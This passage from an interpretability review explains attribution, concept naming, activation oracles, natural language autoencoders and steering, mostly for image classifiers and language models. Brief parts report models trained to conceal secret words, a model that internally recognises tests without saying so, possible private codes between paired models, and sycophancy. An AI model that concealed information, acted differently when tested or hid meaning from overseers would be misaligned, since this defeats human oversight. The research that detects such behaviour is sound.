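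Rankings of hidden units by influence and by activation were tested in the image classifier VGG16 by keeping only a layer's top-ranked units and setting the rest to zero. The whole network recognised 65% of pelicans, compared with 95% for the best selection by influence and 79% for the best by activation. Neither selection mistook other classes for pelicans. Selecting by influence also worked better for the other four classes tested. Because the reduced networks did better than the original, they show which units can identify a pelican but do not reproduce the original network's decisions.

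A more recent method looks for groups of units that act together. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, call it CODEC. They applied it to ResNet-50 as follows:

1. Run each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network and take the logit of the predicted class as the output to explain.
2. Compute integrated gradients for every hidden unit, using ten steps.
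3. Add up the scores over all positions in a channel, which gives one contribution per channel and image.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on these contributions, separately for each layer.

Step 2 took about four hours on one graphics processor for 16 layers. A version based on activation times gradient took 1.3 hours.

The contributions were sparser than the activations in every layer, and they became sparser with depth. Melander and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index. For n channels, it is

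sparsity = (√n − Σ|c_j| / √(Σc_j²)) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. For example, contributions of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give an index of 0.74. The result means that many channels are active on an image but contribute little to the predicted class, and that in later layers a smaller share of the channels accounts for most of the logit.

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but contributions can be, because an active unit can lower the logit. Melander and colleagues added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, at other positions in the image. If a channel's positive and negative contributions are 5 and −5, its total is 0, which hides both. In later layers, the positive and negative sums became progressively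 less correlated, and each channel's contributions were more often of one sign. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both signs to cancel correlations between neighbouring parts of an image, but they did not test this explanation.

The autoencoder rewrites each image's contributions as a sum of a few patterns, or modes:

c ≈ z₁m₁ + z₂m₂ + … + z_k m_k

Each mode m lists how strongly each channel takes part, and the loading z measures how much of that mode is used for the image. The researchers used only positive contributions and allowed three times as many modes as channels. The modes explained 85% of the variance on average. A second set of autoencoders, trained on activations, explained 84%.

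The contribution modes followed ImageNet classes more closely than the activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. The autoencoder never saw the class labels, but contributions still had an advantage in this comparison because they are calculated from the logit of the predicted class. The network's answer therefore affects every contribution score, while activations in a middle layer contain no such information from the output.

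The ablation tests are better evidence. For the class "black widow", a kind of spider, Melander and colleagues removed the most prominent channels in the two modes that best followed the class, 2% of the layer. Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but hardly changed on other classes. When they instead kept only selected channels, the network could still recognise black widows but little else.

They repeated both tests across all 1,000 classes. Channels from contribution modes were more reliable than channels from activation modes, and removing fewer of them stopped the network from recognizing a class. The removals became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks. Because both sets of modes came from the same type of autoencoder, the comparison shows the advantage of contributions over activations, but not how much the modes improve on ranking channels by their average contribution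 to a class.

In a vision transformer, contribution modes again gave better targets than activation modes, but the effects were weaker. Removing an MLP or attention layer from one block lowered accuracy by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information past it. For the same reason, the contributions of one layer do not add up to the whole output. In the deeper half of the network, removing channels from a class's activation modes harmed other classes more than the class itself.

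Melander and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on the margin between the two highest-scoring classes. The contributions were about as sparse as before, and the autoencoders explained over 85% of their variance in the four layers tested.

### When scores and interventions disagree

Even a correct attribution can differ from an ablation result, because the two measure different things. The table compares them for three simple functions, with a baseline of 0. Each cell gives the value for h₁, then h₂.

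| Output and activations | Activation times gradient | Integrated gradients | Fall in output when removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h₁ + h₂) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| min(h₁, h₂) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| h₁h₂ at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

In the first row, either unit can replace the other. Integrated gradients divide the credit between them, although removing just one has no effect. In the second row, the output requires both units, but integrated gradients credit only the smaller one, which limits the output all along the path. The Shapley value, which averages each unit's effect over every order of adding the units, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective. In the third row, removing either unit eliminates the whole output, so the separate effects add up to 2 even though the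 output is 1.

Redundancy has large effects in trained networks too. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in transformers that sort sequences, removing a single component with a high gradient score lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing all such components together lowered it by 43.8%. The gradient scores overstated the importance of each component alone but correctly indicated that the group was important.

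Curvature between the unit and the output causes other errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patching in language models. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. If δ is the change in a component's activation, the largest part of the error is usually

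error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This term costs one more backward pass. Dividing its size by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score, which flags estimates that need correction. In GPT-2 on the task with two names, one attention head ranked 7th by real patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

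The correction can also fail. In one smaller model, it raised the error on the names task from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for a single step. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%. A single step would also fail for the saturated unit, since both its slope and its curvature are 0 at h = 2.

Attention blocks can saturate in a similar way. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients missed many important inputs to attention because the attention weights were already close to their limits. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that attribution patching scores had a correlation of only 0.089 with real patching scores in one robot-control model. However, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that gradients predicted the direction of an SAE feature's effect far more often than probe-based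 scores did. Gradients are therefore a reasonable first screen, but their reliability depends on the model.

Gradient scores sometimes disagree with measured effects only because the two use different baselines. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 types of connection, few enough to test each one. The intervention replaced a connection's signal with its average over other films. Gradient scores that used zero as the baseline had a rank correlation of 0.126 with the measured effects. Changing only the baseline, from zero to the average used in the intervention, raised the correlation to 0.872.

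### Checking a ranking

A ranking of hidden units is a prediction about interventions, so an investigator can test it directly:

1. Compute the scores for the margin, with the same baseline values that the intervention will use.
2. For integrated gradients, check that the scores add up to the change in the margin.
3. Remove units from the top of the ranking, one after another and without putting them back, and record the margin each time.
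4. Do the same with random units from the same layer and with units from a competing ranking.
5. Start again with every unit at its baseline value, and restore units from the top until the original answer returns.

Like swaps in opposite directions, steps 3 and 5 can give different results when units are redundant. They can also differ when the output depends on several units together. For min(h₁, h₂), removing either unit destroys the output, and restoring only one does not bring it back. An explanation that passes the removal test identifies units necessary for the answer, while passing the restoring test shows that the identified units are enough to produce it.

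Dhamdhere and colleagues ran the removal test on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 channels, chosen by conductance, changed the predicted class, and only three photographs required removing more than ten. When they removed the ten channels with the highest average gradient along the path, the prediction changed for only five photographs.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed top-ranked channels one at a time. Activation times gradient did best, with a correlation of 0.92 between scores and effects, compared with 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They regard this test as biased because removing one channel is much like taking a gradient. But it is the right test for predicting what would happen without one particular channel, and activation times gradient, the simpler score, may be the better choice for that purpose.

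When the ranking is supposed to explain a whole class, the investigator should choose the units on some images and test them on others. Repeating the removals with a different replacement value also helps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared zero and mean ablation by removing sets of neurons from language models. The losses of accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.80, whether the neurons were ranked by integrated gradients or by relevance. The sets chosen using integrated gradients were about equally necessary under both replacements, but in two models the sets chosen by relevance looked clearly less necessary under mean ablation.

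## Naming the features behind a decision

An attribution method can show that a hidden unit added 2.4 to a margin, but nobody can relate that number to what is in a photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. Naming the unit "water" implies both that water in the picture raises the unit's value and that this value influences the answer. Most naming methods test only the first claim, and testing the second requires an intervention.

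### Names for single units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named the units of image classifiers by comparing where a unit is active with where people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they did the following:

1. Run the network on every labelled image and record the unit's activation at each location.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
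3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area M with the area L of each concept, adding up pixels over the images: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both, the score is 400/3,600 = 0.11. This is above the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. The cutoff is low. When the two areas are the same size, they need to overlap by only about 8% to reach it. The score also penalises concepts that cover many pixels. A unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so a colour that covers more than an eighth of them cannot reach 0.04, even if every pixel the unit marks is that colour.

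People who looked at the image regions that most activated each unit in a scene classifier accepted 71% of the automatically assigned names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones. These figures cover only units that people had already found interpretable.

Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the 256 units of the last convolutional layer. Like the rotation of the bird classifier, this need not change any of the network's answers, but the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned some features with single units, so it made sense to name units in this layer.

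A unit can't get the right name if its concept is missing from the labelled dataset. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the predefined vocabulary with a search. A language model proposes a name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the name's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better name, for ten rounds. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, about a quarter of the concepts it found were missing from the predefined vocabulary.

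In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the units' activations separated generated pictures of the named concepts from control pictures with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best earlier naming method. Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited the named concept out of images and measured how far the unit's activation fell. Both tests check what activates a unit, but a unit can pass them and still have no influence on the class, like the eye-colour unit in the toy bird classifier.

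### Concept activation vectors

A feature that lies along a direction may have no unit of its own. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a name and use examples to find a direction for it. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), can measure whether stripes push a network towards the class "zebra":

1. Collect pictures with stripes and a set of random pictures.
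2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by their activations in one layer. Its weight vector, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra logit changes along v: S = ∇logit(h) · v
4. Count the photographs for which S is positive: TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1), S is 0.4, so a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit. For a photograph with a gradient of (−1, 0.5), S is −0.2. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so it can be 1 even if stripes hardly affect the logit. At the last hidden layer, where the gradient is the same for every image, the score can only be 0 or 1.

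Even two random sets of pictures produce a vector with a score, so Kim and colleagues refit each concept's vector against different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, this test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras. The test checks whether an effect is consistent, so a small effect can pass. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs passes.

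To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different rate of wrong captions for each network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each relied on the image. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely tracked that accuracy. Fifty people tried to judge from maps of important pixels whether the image or the caption mattered more, and they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

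A TCAV score can also help explain a mistake. A network that grades diabetic eye disease often gave grade 2 to patients who should have had grade 1. One type of aneurysm had a high TCAV score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with more severe disease.

But a concept's vector also captures whatever else tends to appear with the concept in the examples. When Kim and colleagues fitted a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by it, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits. This was harmless for sorting pictures, but a high TCAV score for such a vector could be due to the suits alone.

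The vector can also tilt away from the concept to cancel noise. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the channels are (s + d, d). Let s measure stripes, d measure an unrelated brightness, and the logit be −d. Stripes have no effect on the logit, but the concept activation vector is (0.71, −0.71). The gradient is (0, −1), so S is 0.71 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. Refitting against other random pictures would not expose the error, because the vector would be almost the same each time. Using the activation pattern (1, 0) in place of the vector gives S = 0.

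Scores also vary between layers. In GoogLeNet, stripes affected the "zebra" classification mainly in earlier layers, while a concept for race affected "ping-pong ball" more strongly near the output. Such a difference can come from how the network processes the concept or from a worse vector in one of the layers, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Several concepts at once

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing one concept at a time is misleading. Suppose a classifier of brain scans responds only to sex, and sex and income correlate at 0.5 in the test data. Income alone then predicts 25% of the variance in the classifier's output, although the classifier does not use income. Once we know a person's sex, income predicts nothing more.

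They also object that separate scores do not show how much of a layer all the concepts together leave unexplained. They add that the scores are hard to compare, because researchers use accuracy for categories and R² for numbers, and neither is on a common scale across layers.

ICON, which they published in August 2026, instead divides a layer's variance among all the concepts and the outcome, which is the variable that the network learns to predict:

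1. Rescale every unit, every concept and the outcome to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of units and the weighted sum of concepts (including the outcome) that have the largest covariance with each other. This technique is partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair accounts for and look for the next pair, until a new one adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
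4. Within each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights. Credit each concept only with the variance that higher-ranked concepts have not already explained.
5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder add up to 1. In the example with sex and income, sex ranks first and income has a share of 0.

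Step 4 is a convention, since no calculation can determine which of two correlated concepts should be assigned the variance they share. This convention can hide a real influence. Suppose a unit computes a + 0.9b, where a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The unit depends on them almost equally, but step 4 assigns 91% of the variance to a and 9% to b. Rane and colleagues accept this rule because it reduces false alarms when someone screens a model for shortcuts.

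They first tested ICON on artificial images, where they could intervene on each concept and measure its true share of a layer's variance. They scored error from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. In the two layers before the logit, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the logit itself, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant concepts rose to 8 to 12 times its original level, while ICON's estimate rose by at most 20%.

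In the second test, Rane and colleagues pasted a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images in a set of skin lesion photographs and trained ten classifiers. The lens's share of the importance in the logits rose from about 0% to 43% as the lens became a better shortcut for identifying melanoma in the training images.

They then tested the classifier trained on images without the lens on images in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. ICON's figure for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's rose to as much as 12%. The classifier's early layers encoded the lens because it was visible in the test images, but later layers filtered it out. In a classifier that had learned the shortcut, the lens's share stayed large up to the logits.

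A network trained on brain scans recognised binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The true amount that each feature contributed to its output was unknown. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, whereas a probe also pointed to several health measures and to binge drinking itself. Retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced its accuracy to 53.3%, which supports ICON's attribution.

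A second network predicted people's age. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to age and less than 1% to the 30 other concepts together, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highest after age. Rane and colleagues checked eight concepts for any link to the prediction once age and the other seven were known. They found a link for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, but none for employment status or sex.

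ICON assumes that layers encode concepts linearly, so the share of variance it leaves unexplained can come from a missing concept or from one encoded nonlinearly. Because ICON measures variance, it can also assign a large share to a concept that later layers ignore. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers and then confirming its role with a separate test.

### Names for SAE features

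Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without a list of concepts, so someone has to name the directions afterwards. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) does this for a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage before classification represents each photograph as a grid of 49 locations, with a vector of 768 numbers for each. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these vectors, and it reproduced 99.8% of their variance.

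To name a feature, Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most. Sharma then ran further tests on eight features with recognisable themes. One responded to the struts between the wings of biplanes and another to the cockpits of old warplanes. The names were approximate. For example, a feature for rear landing gear also responded to engines. All of its top 50 patches showed Boeing 737s, so we can't tell from them whether the feature detects landing gear, the 737, or a combination.

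Sharma then compared blurring the image where the feature was most active with setting the feature to zero inside the network.

| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's logit | Fall for a random control | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |
| Suppress the feature at one location | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all locations | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |

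The features marked parts of the image that mattered, but no single feature carried much of the evidence. Sharma suggests that the classifier spreads the evidence over several features and locations, and the activations support this. Blurring one patch lowered the feature's activation by 0.31 on average, and blurring nine lowered it by 1.58. An activation cannot fall below 0, so it must have averaged at least 1.58 before blurring. Blurring one patch therefore removed at most a fifth of the activation, while suppressing the feature removed all of it. But blurring the patch lowered the logit far more than suppression did, so nearly all of the blur's effect must have come through other features.

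The design also explains part of the difference. After this stage, the network averages over the 49 locations, so changing one feature at one of them has little effect. The random controls for suppression are weak too, because a feature chosen at random from 8,192 is probably already inactive. A better test of a name like "landing gear" would simultaneously suppress all the features that respond to landing gear.

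### Asking questions about activations

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about the activations of a target model. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activation vectors v to the representation h at each placeholder:

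h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle receives v's direction but not its original length. An investigator could supply activations from a film review and ask, "Is this a positive sentiment?"

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions to the target model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty of these had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on a model's internals.

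In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training. It identified the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as a method that required tuning for each task.

The oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the input text from the target's activations and working out the answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the oracle found a conclusion in the activations.

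*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this by giving the reader model only the original text and the question. On some tasks, adding the activations did not improve the model's answers.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained target models on invented facts about 100 fictional people and gave them prompts that contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time when asked for that person's favourite food or sport, compared with about 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles must have got some of this information from the activations, because it was not in the text. But most of their answers were wrong, and they usually answered even when they had little evidence.

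An oracle can also infer something that the target model did not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has detected several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine these clues and answer "Irish". That answer would be wrong as an explanation of the model's decision, even if the user was Irish.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) tried to reduce vague answers and invented details. They wrote new training questions about what a model would do next in its reasoning, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the preceding text alone. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles' answers were more specific but still often contained invented details.

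The earlier oracles scored poorly partly because of how researchers had measured their performance. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%, but the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" separated the yes cases from the no cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

Repeating a question helps to identify unreliable answers. In a version of the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Repetition doesn't expose errors that the oracle makes every time.

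### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two language models. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared error

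‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Both models first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would be thinking about as it reads a passage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that allow a better reconstruction of the activations. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after the first stage.

An investigator can test an NLA's text by editing it. The reconstructor converts the original and edited versions into activations, and the difference Δ between them serves as a steering vector:

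h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and steered the model at that position. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", although steering worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme.

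Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common than after steering with a random vector, even though the edit named no number. This is good evidence that the reward affected the choice between odd and even. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

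They also looked for signs that the model represented its situation as a test without saying so. The NLA's texts referred to testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model itself never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried this. The rates are useful for comparisons, but they do not measure how strongly the model represents the possibility of a test.

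NLAs also invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's text named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

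More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Their share stayed roughly constant in the Claude NLAs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made the texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. They slowed the increase in unsupported details by rewarding texts that distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by extending the method, in some cases to use activations from several layers and positions. They also found that long training could worsen results on some model-auditing tasks.

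### Plausible and faithful names

A reconstruction can be accurate even when the description is false. Suppose a layer has only two states, one for pictures of lakes and one for pictures of forests. If the verbalizer writes "forest" for the lake state and "lake" for the forest state, the reconstructor can learn this convention and rebuild both states perfectly, so the training error is zero even though every description is false.

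*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar result with a small Qwen model. An NLA whose first training texts were entirely implausible reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary NLAs, while 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. Other NLAs' texts therefore sound sensible largely because their training started from Claude's guesses, so their sensible tone is weak evidence that they are true.

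The two models may also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, which reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests for one by giving the text to a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer. If only the original reconstructor can use some of the wording, that wording is part of a private code.

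Even a text that any reconstructor could use may identify an activation without describing it, as an address identifies a house. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls an explanation of a state faithful when it correctly describes the state's role in producing the output. This is stricter than the definition in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which applies "faithful" to individual claims and does not require them to describe what later layers do. The stricter definition is the relevant one for explaining a decision.

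A feature's name can fit every example that someone has looked at and still be wrong. In the toy bird classifier, the pictures with the highest values for the second unit might all show lakes, which would suggest the name "water". But the unit had the same value, 1.2, for a lake and a blue wall, so "blue background" might be a better name. Pictures of blue walls and muddy ponds would show which name was better. If the unit responded to the walls but not the ponds, "water" would be the wrong name.

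The corrected name would still describe only what activates the unit. The evidence that the unit decided the lakeside landbird's label came from an intervention, setting the unit to its average value.

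## Changing decisions by editing representations or how they are used

Once interventions have shown that a feature causes wrong decisions, an investigator can change the representation while the network runs, change the weights applied to it, or train the network to rely on other features. The table compares these options, using the water background in the toy bird classifier as an example.

| What changes | In the bird classifier | What it needs | Main risk |
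|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The background value goes from 1.2 to 0 | A direction or a replacement value, and access to the activations on every run | The edit is the wrong size for some inputs or damages other information |
| The weights | The background's weight goes from 2 to 0 | A feature that the investigator can separate from the others | The edit affects every input, including those where the feature helped |
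| The training | A penalty discourages any weight on the background | Training data, computing time and examples of the feature | The network encodes the feature in a form that the penalty misses |

Last-layer retraining made the Waterbirds classifiers rely less on backgrounds by using balanced data to change the weights. The methods below use other information about the unwanted feature, such as its name, location or direction.

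### Steering

The simplest edit to a forward pass adds a fixed vector to the representation:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets how far to push along it. In the bird classifier, v = (0, 1, 0) and α = −1.2 change the lakeside landbird's margin from 0.9 to −1.5, which corrects its label. But the same vector lowers every photograph's margin by 2.4. The margin of a waterbird in front of a forest, which is already mislabeled, falls from −0.9 to −3.3. The classifier also depends on the background as much as before, since replacing a lake with a forest still changes the margin by 4.8. At the last hidden layer, steering with a fixed vector only adds a constant to each class's score, so it is better suited to shifting all decisions in one direction than to making a network ignore a feature.

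Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used this kind of shift to steer two language models away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Each of their 300 test questions stated the user's opinion on a philosophical issue and offered two answers. The margin was the log probability of the answer that matched the opinion minus that of the other answer. They calculated v as the difference in mean activations between sycophantic and honest answers to about 2,000 other questions. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B agreed with the user 59.7% of the time, and steering lowered this by 8.9 points.

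They also tried vectors from a public library, which came from models playing a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate. These were nearly at right angles to the first vector, but on average they had 68% of its effect on the margin in Gemma and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. A vector can therefore change a decision without lying along the feature that originally produced that decision.

A difference of means is a sensible first choice for v, as the comparison with probe weights showed, and an SAE's dictionary can supply other candidates. The vector can also depend on the input. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, repeatedly moved a hidden state in the direction that lowered a probe's error:

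h ← h − δ · ∇loss(probe(h), desired value)

They used this to give a CIFAR-10 classifier a correct hint about whether each image showed an animal or a vehicle. Accuracy rose from about 51% to between 53% and 54%, so the later layers could evidently use the hint, though not very effectively. Tucker and colleagues point out that an edit has no effect if two units hold the same information and the probe has learned to read one while the network uses the other, as may happen. Training the probe with dropout forces it to read both, and this improved the results.

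Researchers need to tune the strength α on data not used in the final test. Activations differ greatly in length between models, so Kelkar and colleagues needed an α of 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets α to a fraction of the activation's length, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they steered with edited descriptions. This makes values easier to compare, but the same fraction can still have different effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the steering strength grew with the typical length of a layer's activations. In one small language model, it was about 2.5 times as high at layer 24 as at layer 22, and steering at layer 24 made the output incoherent. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes two rules that vary α during a run. One increases α when a probe's score is low, and the other steers only the first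 few positions.

Steering a model too strongly breaks it, and this can look like success. Qwen agreed with users 84% of the time before steering. If steering leaves it choosing at random, the rate falls to 50%, which seems like a large reduction in sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues therefore flagged any setting where the rate was near 50% and the margin was close to the one produced by random vectors. They also read the model's answers and found that one oversteered version repeated "the truth that is the truth" in a loop. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text gives an earlier warning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), cross-entropy rose and the text became less coherent as uniform steering grew stronger.

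### Rebuilding the representation without a cue

A fixed vector cannot take account of what each photograph would look like without its cue. Evidence Reset, which Wang and Lu published in November 2026, instead estimates the activations that the network would have had without the cue and puts them in place of the real ones. It leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and trains two small additional networks:

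1. For each training image, make a version without the cue and measure locality L and withdrawability W at every layer.
2. Among the layers where local replacement still works, find the one with the highest value of (1 − L) · W.
3. Train a selector to predict this layer from the original image and a mask of the cue's location. The selector can also choose to leave the image alone.
4. Train a second network to fill in the activations under the mask from those around it, so that they match the activations and the prediction for the cue-free image.

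The score in step 2 is higher for a layer where the cue has begun to spread but replacing its original location still removes most of its effect. A layer with L = 0.6 and W = 0.9 scores 0.36, while a later layer with L = 0.3 and W = 0.7 scores 0.49 and is the better choice. For a new image, the method needs only the image and the mask.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The residual is the distance between the edited prediction and the cue-free prediction, divided by the distance before editing, so 0 means the edit removed the cue's influence.

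| Method | Waterbirds, accuracy | Waterbirds, residual | UrbanCars, accuracy | UrbanCars, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Removing the cue from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Rebuilding at the best fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

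Evidence Reset also kept mean accuracy on Waterbirds at 96.3%, compared with 96.8% after standard training. Its advantage seems to come mainly from choosing a layer for each image. In another comparison, averaged over both datasets, Wang and Lu used LEACE to erase the cue under the mask at one fixed layer, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% and a residual of 0.28. Rebuilding the activations at a fixed layer gave similar results (82.7% and 0.29), while Evidence Reset achieved 85.6% and 0.16. After LEACE, a linear probe on the last hidden layer identified the cue with 50.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing, yet more than a quarter of the cue's influence remained.

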